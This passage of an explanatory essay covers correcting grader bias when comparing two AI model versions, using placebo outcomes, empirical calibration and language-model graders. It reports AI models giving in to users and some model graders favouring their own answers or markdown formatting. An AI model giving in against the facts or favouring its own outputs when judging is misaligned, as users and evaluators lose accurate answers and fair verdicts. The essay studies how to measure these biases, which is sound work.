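So B comes out firmer than A unless the bias in the target was at least twice as large as the bias in the placebo. It is more useful for the company to debate whether that is plausible than whether the two biases were exactly equal. Sampling error makes the conclusion less certain. If the errors in the two differences are independent, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 4.3 points when m is 1, and its 95% interval runs from −17.4 to −0.6. If m is even slightly above 1, the interval includes zero.

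Whether two biases are equal also depends on how they are measured. Rohde and Hazlett recommend measuring each bias relative to the spread of its ratings, especially when the two outcomes use different scales. "Gave in" ratings vary somewhat more than "dismissive" ratings, so assuming the biases are equal relative to spread gives a corrected difference of −7.8 points instead of −9. The choice of measure would matter more if one category were a yes/no question and the other used a five-point scale.

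A simulation by Rohde and Hazlett shows how an incomplete correction can mislead. Among its 5,000 simulated adults, exercise reduced the chance of heart disease by about 10 percentage points. But a hidden factor, socioeconomic status, affected both exercise and heart disease, and made exercise appear to increase the risk by 17 points. The placebo treatment was vitamin supplements, which had no effect on heart disease. Subtracting the apparent effect of vitamins removed most of the bias, but exercise still appeared to raise the risk by 1 point. Rescaling the biases gave −2 points, which had the right sign but was still too small. The range of ratios that Rohde and Hazlett considered plausible, 0 to 3 on the rescaled measure, included the true ratio of 1.45.

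### A few good controls or many ordinary ones

Epidemiologists disagree about what to do when they cannot find a placebo outcome with exactly the same bias as the target. Bots and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Lipsitch and colleagues use one or a few controls, each of which must share the target's sources of bias. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues use many controls, which need only meet the no-effect condition, and estimate from the spread of the results how large the bias in this kind of study tends to be.

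Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, repeated published studies of whether the tuberculosis drug isoniazid caused liver injury and whether the antidepressant sertraline caused gut bleeding. They then applied the same methods to drugs that should not cause the problem being studied. They had enough data to test 34 of 37 such drugs for liver injury and 46 of 67 for bleeding. At the usual 5% threshold, the method used for isoniazid wrongly gave significant results for 17 of the 34 drugs. The two methods used for sertraline each did so for 33 of the 46.

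Their solution, empirical calibration, replaces the usual assumption of no bias with a normal distribution fitted to the controls' results. If μ is the average bias, σ is its standard deviation and SE is the standard error of the target difference,

z = (target difference − μ) / √(σ² + SE²)

Suppose the company had used 20 placebo categories and found an average bias of −6 points with a standard deviation of 4. The target difference is −18 with a standard error of 3.2. Without calibration, z is −18 / 3.2, or about −5.6. With calibration it is

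(−18 + 6) / √(4² + 3.2²) = −12 / 5.1 ≈ −2.3

The p-value rises from less than one in a million to about 0.02. B still seems firmer, but the evidence is much weaker.

The standard deviation of 4 is the spread of the biases themselves, excluding measurement noise. If each placebo difference had a standard error of 2.8, the 20 measured differences would have a standard deviation of about 4.9. The company would have to remove this noise before using the formula, as Schuemie and colleagues do when they fit the distribution.

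More ratings in the target category would reduce SE but not σ. In this example, a target difference between about −14 and +2 points could not become significant however many conversations the graders read, because it could be due to the kind of bias they showed in the placebo categories.

The spread of bias across controls can matter even if the average bias is close to zero. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* reports 22 control outcomes with an average hazard ratio of 1.02, so subtracting that average would have changed very little. But individual controls were biased in both directions, and 10 of the 22 were significant before calibration at a strict threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the controls were significant, and neither were any of the eight skin diseases the study was about.

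#### The objections to calibration

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, object that calibration depends on the bias being normally distributed and on investigators estimating its mean and variance correctly. The target's bias must also resemble the controls' biases. In one of their simulations, the controls were strongly biased, with an average odds ratio of 3, but the comparisons of interest had little bias, so calibration overcorrected.

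Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, reply that no sensible researcher would continue with a method that gave such bad results for every control. Real controls also vary much more than the simulated ones. Their controls for a comparison of two painkillers included ingrowing nails and obsessive compulsive disorder. They calibrated each control using all the others, and about 5% were significant, as they should be. However, they acknowledge that this check shows only that the controls can stand in for one another, not that they can stand in for the outcome of interest.

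They also accept that calibration makes real effects harder to detect, but they blame the biased study rather than the method. In a crude comparison of the painkillers, no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could have been significant after calibration. Once the researchers matched similar patients, the bias was small and calibration made little difference. This gives the company a reason to blind the graders before calibrating their ratings.

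Both approaches need some argument about shared bias. Schuemie and colleagues say that controls should represent the biases the target might have, so in a study of diet, other foods would be good controls and the last digit of someone's postcode would be a poor one. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI ratings. Suppose the company added 20 categories with no room for opinion, such as whether the first answer was in English, and found no bias in any of them. The average bias would shrink from −6 to −3, and z would go from −2.3 to about −2.9. The evidence that B is firmer would look stronger because the company had added irrelevant categories.

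Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, support this concern with simulations in which they knew the true effects. Under most kinds of bias, 95% intervals contained the true effect more often after calibration, but calibration did not consistently bring the estimates closer to it. Calibration made a large difference when the controls shared the target's sources of bias, and helped a little when they did not. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, addresses calibration when only some of the controls are valid.

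The same graders rate all 20 categories after reading the same conversations, so the categories are not like 20 separate drugs. If one strong impression drives ten of the ratings, the company has fewer than 20 independent measurements of bias. Even with 20 independent measurements, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 6.6 points, which would put z between −3.0 and −1.6. Graders who have to answer 20 questions about every conversation may also become careless.

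With AI ratings, a few well-chosen categories therefore seem more practical. If their results conflict, the company still has to decide how to handle them. Bots and colleagues warn that averaging controls with opposite biases can suggest that there is no bias. They mention that investigators could rank the controls beforehand by how well each is likely to meet the assumptions, so that they know which result to trust most.

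### Two more elaborate corrections

Statisticians have developed corrections that do not require equal biases, but designed them mainly for confounding by a hidden cause. The company does not have that problem, so to use these corrections it would have to treat its graders' opinions as the hidden cause.

The control outcome calibration approach uses the target outcome to represent the hidden cause. *Single Proxy Control* (2023) explains that it treats the placebo outcome as an imperfect measure of what the target outcome would have been without the treatment. In the company's case, this is the "gave in" rating that each conversation would have received if it had come from A. The method assumes that if investigators knew this rating, the version would tell them nothing more about the "dismissive" rating. They then fit

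dismissive = b₀ + b₁ × version + b₂ × gave in

and estimate the effect of the version on the "gave in" ratings as −b₁ / b₂.

This method can fail badly in the company's example. If a halo explains the placebo result, graders of either version call the first answer dismissive in 55% of the conversations where they think the assistant gave in and in 5% of the others. So b₁ is 0, b₂ is 0.5, and the estimated effect is zero. That would mean B is no firmer than A, but the answer key shows an 8-point difference. If expectation explains the result, and "dismissive" ratings are unrelated to "gave in" ratings within each version, b₂ is zero and the method gives no estimate.

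The original method makes two other assumptions that are doubtful for human ratings. On a numerical scale, it requires the treatment to change every rating by the same amount, but a firmer assistant can improve only the conversations in which the old assistant would have given way. *Single Proxy Control* removes this requirement, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold note that it is unnecessary for yes/no outcomes when there are only two treatments. The method also assumes that the target outcome has no random error, and human ratings contain a lot of it. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that ordinary random error biases the method, although it would not bias a simple comparison of averages.

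*A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (Miao, Shi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that adds a placebo treatment to the placebo outcome. For the placebo treatment, the company might ask graders beforehand how much they liked B's launch announcement. Their answers cannot change how B behaved, but should reflect their opinion of B. The method uses the placebo treatment to help identify a formula, called a confounding bridge, that converts placebo ratings into a quantity that responds to the hidden cause exactly as the target ratings do.

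The correction works only if the bridge exists and the two controls capture the hidden cause in enough detail. With yes/no controls, the simplest version of the method allows the hidden cause only two levels, such as liking B or not, but graders' opinions are probably more complicated. The placebo treatment must also have no direct influence on the ratings, yet being asked about an announcement might well improve a grader's mood and so affect the ratings. When Penning de Vries and Groenwold simulated violations of such assumptions, the corrected estimates were sometimes considerably more biased than the uncorrected ones.

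### When to correct and when to warn

Hunter and colleagues say that a control can reveal a flaw in an experiment but cannot repair it afterwards, and recommend using controls in a pilot study. This is good advice for evaluations of AI. An epidemiologist may have to correct the records of patients treated years ago, but the company still has all 800 conversations and can have new, blinded graders read them.

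If the company cannot afford this, or needs to use old ratings whose graders have left, a correction is easier to defend when the company has measured how the biases are related. It could calculate the ratio of the target's bias to the placebo's bias in earlier comparisons for which it had a sound answer key. Suppose the ratio was always between 0.8 and 1.3 across several pairs of assistants and groups of graders. The corrected difference in the present comparison would then be between −10.8 and −6.3 points, before allowing for sampling error. If the ratio had varied from 0.3 to 3, the range would be −15.3 to +9 points, and the company could only warn readers that the ratings were biased.

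The company should check that the ratio predicts new results, for example by correcting each earlier comparison with a ratio calculated from the others. It should also rule out a halo effect by having graders rate the first answers without seeing the replies. A ratio measured for firmness may not apply to warmth, so the company would need separate evidence before correcting ratings of warmth.

The fixed-content test described earlier avoids this difficulty. In that example, B's name alone lowered the "gave in" rate by 8 points. If the test used the same kinds of replies and graders as the main evaluation, the company would have a good reason to subtract those 8 points from the original difference of −18, leaving −10. This would remove only the effect of the name, so any preference for B's style would remain. The company should therefore publish both figures and explain which bias it has removed.

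## Can a language-model grader serve as the control?

The company has no answer key for warmth, and recruiting new blinded graders takes time. It could instead give the rubric and all 800 conversations to a language model and treat the model's ratings as a check on its human graders.

A language-model grader would be cheap. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, put the cost of comparing two answers at roughly $0.001 to $0.015, so 800 comparisons would cost at most about $12. By contrast, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, needed about 200 hours of people's time to label the feedback that five models had written on students' programs. Language-model graders can also be very consistent. When Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, repeated 816 comparisons in a different order, every verdict stayed the same, whereas people in an experiment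 described earlier repeated only 68% of their choices after three days.

Blinding is easier too. The company can submit each conversation separately, without the version's name, so the model cannot learn to recognise A's style as a person might. It doesn't get tired, and its standards should not drift unless the provider updates it. Its ratings can also match people's closely. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language-model graders of riddle answers agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

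### Repeatable errors

A language-model grader is close to a judgement-free metric, since it applies a fixed procedure and the human graders' opinions cannot change its output. But nobody can inspect its rule, whereas anyone can read the company's script to see why it wrongly marks "I stand by what I said" as giving in. The language model also has to interpret each reply, which it learned to do from human writing and often from human ratings. Its consistency removes much of the noise but none of the differential bias.

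Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this weakness hardly affected overall accuracy. A language-model grader that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

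Such a language-model grader could make the company's graders look much worse than they are. Suppose it missed three-quarters of the conversations in which an assistant gave in, and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. If the true rates were 38% for A and 30% for B, as in the answer key, it would flag 12.0% of A's conversations and 10.3% of B's. That gap is less than 2 points, compared with the 18 the company's graders had reported, so the company might conclude that B had barely improved.

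Jain and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each language-model grader's error rates from feedback that people had already labelled. With five labelled sets, their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 points. However, the method assumes that a grader's error rates are the same whichever system wrote the text. The company cannot assume this, because it is worried that the error rates differ between systems.

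### What changes the verdict

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the text being graded. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 200 answers to questions about videos from each of two datasets. Its prompt included four worked examples of accepted or rejected answers. The researchers changed the examples but kept the 200 answers the same:

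| Examples in the prompt | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of each (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Only one set of examples favoured acceptance, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A simpler test with one example per prompt found an effect in the same direction. The results for balanced examples are also less impressive than they look. With the first balanced set, the language-model grader wrongly accepted 40 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 42, so its errors almost cancelled out.

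If the company used the same lenient prompt to grade both assistants, the prompt would not necessarily favour either, but it would hide real differences between them. Given three examples of accepted answers, Llama accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that the human consensus had rejected.

Irrelevant notes can also change a score. For *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 10 with and without an added note, and the graduate students mentioned earlier compared the two versions on a five-point scale, on which 3 meant equal quality:

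| Added note | Change in Llama's score | Students' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Most earlier reviewers disliked the answer | −1.56 | 2.97 |
| The author is an extremist | −0.94 | 2.98 |
| The claims lack citations | −0.79 | 2.96 |
| Nobody has reviewed this AI output | −0.57 | 2.99 |

Six other language-model graders also gave lower scores when the researchers added negative cues, though the average drop for GPT-4.1 was only 0.36 points. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the students saw both versions together and could tell the answers were the same, whereas Llama scored them one at a time. People who saw only the version with bad reviews might have marked it down too. In any case, the company can delete such notes before grading.

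A reply's formatting can affect which reply a model grader chooses. Soumik asked five models to choose between two responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown headings, bullet points and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 73%. GPT-4o was close to the human figure at 53%.

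The human rate is a rough estimate. Soumik was one of the two annotators, and the two chose the same version on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Still, even a human rate of 70%, the top of the 95% interval, would be well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models. Soumik recommends standardising the formatting before grading.

### A bias that mostly disappeared

Some reported biases disappear under a better comparison. Several studies have found that language-model graders prefer their own answers even when another model's answer is better. But a model that answered a question wrongly may also be bad at judging other answers to it, so it might choose its own simply because it cannot tell which is right.

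Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for self-preference by replacing the language-model grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Any preference for the substitute cannot be self-preference, so it serves as a baseline. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B favoured its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, which was 5.1 points below the baseline. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own 54.1% of the time, 20 points above the baseline.

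So some self-preference is real, but the estimates for subjective tasks are less certain because the researchers used other language models to judge which answers were better.

A language-model grader that cannot judge hard questions may be equally unreliable for A and B, but one that rates its own writing too highly would favour whichever assistant was built on the same model. The company can reduce the risk of this bias by choosing a grader from a different developer.

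### What a correct answer adds

Language-model graders do much better when they have a correct answer to compare with. For Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, experts marked 1,200 responses to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. The researchers then had five models mark the responses with different reference answers. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the language-model graders agreed with the experts as follows:

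| Reference answer | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

Without a correct reference, language-model graders agreed well with the experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its kappa with the experts was only 0.16 when it chose between two responses using its own answer as the reference. With a human-written reference, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) likewise found that the information given to a language-model grader mattered more than which of three models was used, although the models' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

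Reference answers also need checking. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. Experts took about an hour to write and verify each question and answer for the team's own benchmark.

The company already has a key with the correct answer to each of its 400 questions. A language-model grader given this key may recognise "I stand by what I said" as holding firm, which the script cannot do. The grader would then be useful for applying the key, though its accuracy would still depend on the key.

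### Grading two identical answers

Usami and colleagues use the term "dark current" for a language-model grader's tendency to pick a winner between two identical answers. The term originally refers to the small electric current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness. Their test is like a placebo category because the true difference is zero by design.

They used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that supplies better and worse answers. For each question, a language-model grader compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself and, separately, with a worse answer of similar length. It could choose either answer or call a tie. The researchers used a neutral prompt and a stricter one. The results for three of the models were:

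| Language-model grader | Prompt | Picked a winner between identical answers | Chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |

The second row shows why testing a grader on identical answers isn't enough by itself. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 never preferred one of two identical answers, but it also rated many pairs with real differences as ties. A language-model grader that always output "tie" would get a perfect score on identical answers. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose well between different answers, but it gave two false preferences on identical ones, so the researchers could not rule out a false-preference rate above their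 5% limit.

How often a grader fails on identical pairs also depends on the kind of text. In an earlier trial, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of blank answers. The combined failure rate of 67% was no guide to how it judged real writing.

Comparing identical responses cannot reveal a preference for one style, as with the company's stored first answers. Soumik's five models hardly favoured either position when the two responses were the same, although four of the models strongly preferred markdown.

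Usami and colleagues ran a stronger test using pairs of short programs that were written differently but did the same thing. They checked this by running the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in all, so equivalence did not depend on anyone's judgement. Three language-model graders called all 96 equivalent pairs ties. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, also chose the correct program in every pair that contained a faulty one. The programs were simple and came from only eight templates, so the graders might do worse on harder code.

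### Circular validation

Developers often justify a language-model grader by showing that it agrees with human raters. Using the same grader to check whether those raters are right is circular.

Suppose the company tries two prompts for the language-model grader. The grader rates B 9 points firmer than A with the first prompt and 17 points firmer with the second. The human graders reported a difference of 18 points, so the company decides that the second prompt works better and announces that an automatic check has confirmed its graders' result. But it chose that prompt because the results matched, and the difference in the answer key is only 8 points.

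A language-model grader that shares a bias with human graders will agree with them. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and models, therefore treats agreement as a sign of either correct labels or a shared bias.

Human and language-model graders can share a bias even if the company never adjusts the model's prompt to match its human graders. Models trained on human ratings may have learned the same preferences that mislead people, such as a liking for confident prose. Agreement can also hide large errors on particular kinds of answer. The language-model graders in *CulturalRiddles* had high kappas, but they rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct.

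The study by Ahmad and colleagues is slightly circular. Its "human consensus" came from two people, but Claude Opus 4.7 settled the 30 NExT-QA answers on which they disagreed, siding with the more lenient person. Siding with the stricter one would have lowered the consensus from 56.5% to 41.5%. Llama's acceptance rates with balanced examples would have looked about 14 points too high instead of almost matching the consensus. This does not undermine the main finding, because a stricter consensus would have made the 86% acceptance rate look even worse.

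### When a language-model grader adds evidence

A language-model grader adds independent evidence only if it tends to make different mistakes from the human graders. Adding more models does not guarantee this, because models often share mistakes with one another. If n language-model graders have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten, which made them worth about 3.5. Ignoring the shared errors produced an unjustified significant result in up to 28% of their comparisons between systems. The nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

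Choosing a different kind of model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of automated grader.

These studies compare automated graders with each other, so they cannot tell the company how much a model's mistakes overlap with those of its own graders. To find out, it needs items with judgement-free answers. Assume the company has checked its answer key and found it correct. B gave in during 120 conversations, and the human graders missed 40 of them. Suppose a language-model grader missed 30. Two patterns are possible:

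| | Human graders noticed (80) | Human graders missed (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors: language-model grader missed | 20 | 10 |
| Shared errors: language-model grader missed | 2 | 28 |

The language-model grader is equally accurate in both rows. In the first row, it catches 30 of the 40 failures that the human graders overlooked and misses the other 10. In the second, it repeats 28 of their mistakes and would seem to confirm them. The 10 could easily be about 5 higher or lower by chance, so the company would need more items to detect a small overlap.

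It should make the same comparison for A, and for conversations in which the assistants held firm. It should also compare the language-model grader's error rates for A and B, because a model biased towards A would make different mistakes from graders biased towards B but be no more trustworthy. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, and choosing how to combine the verdicts before grading new data.

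Errors that are independent on questions of fact may not be independent on warmth. The stored first answers allow a check closer to warmth, because A's and B's are identical and therefore equally dismissive. The company must give the language-model grader the whole conversation, because a perfectly repeatable model given only the first answer will rate identical text the same and pass automatically. If the model is given the whole conversation and still rates A's and B's first answers alike, it does not share the bias behind the human graders' 9-point gap. Its warmth ratings would then be worth comparing with theirs, once the company had also tested whether its ratings favour the style of either assistant's replies.
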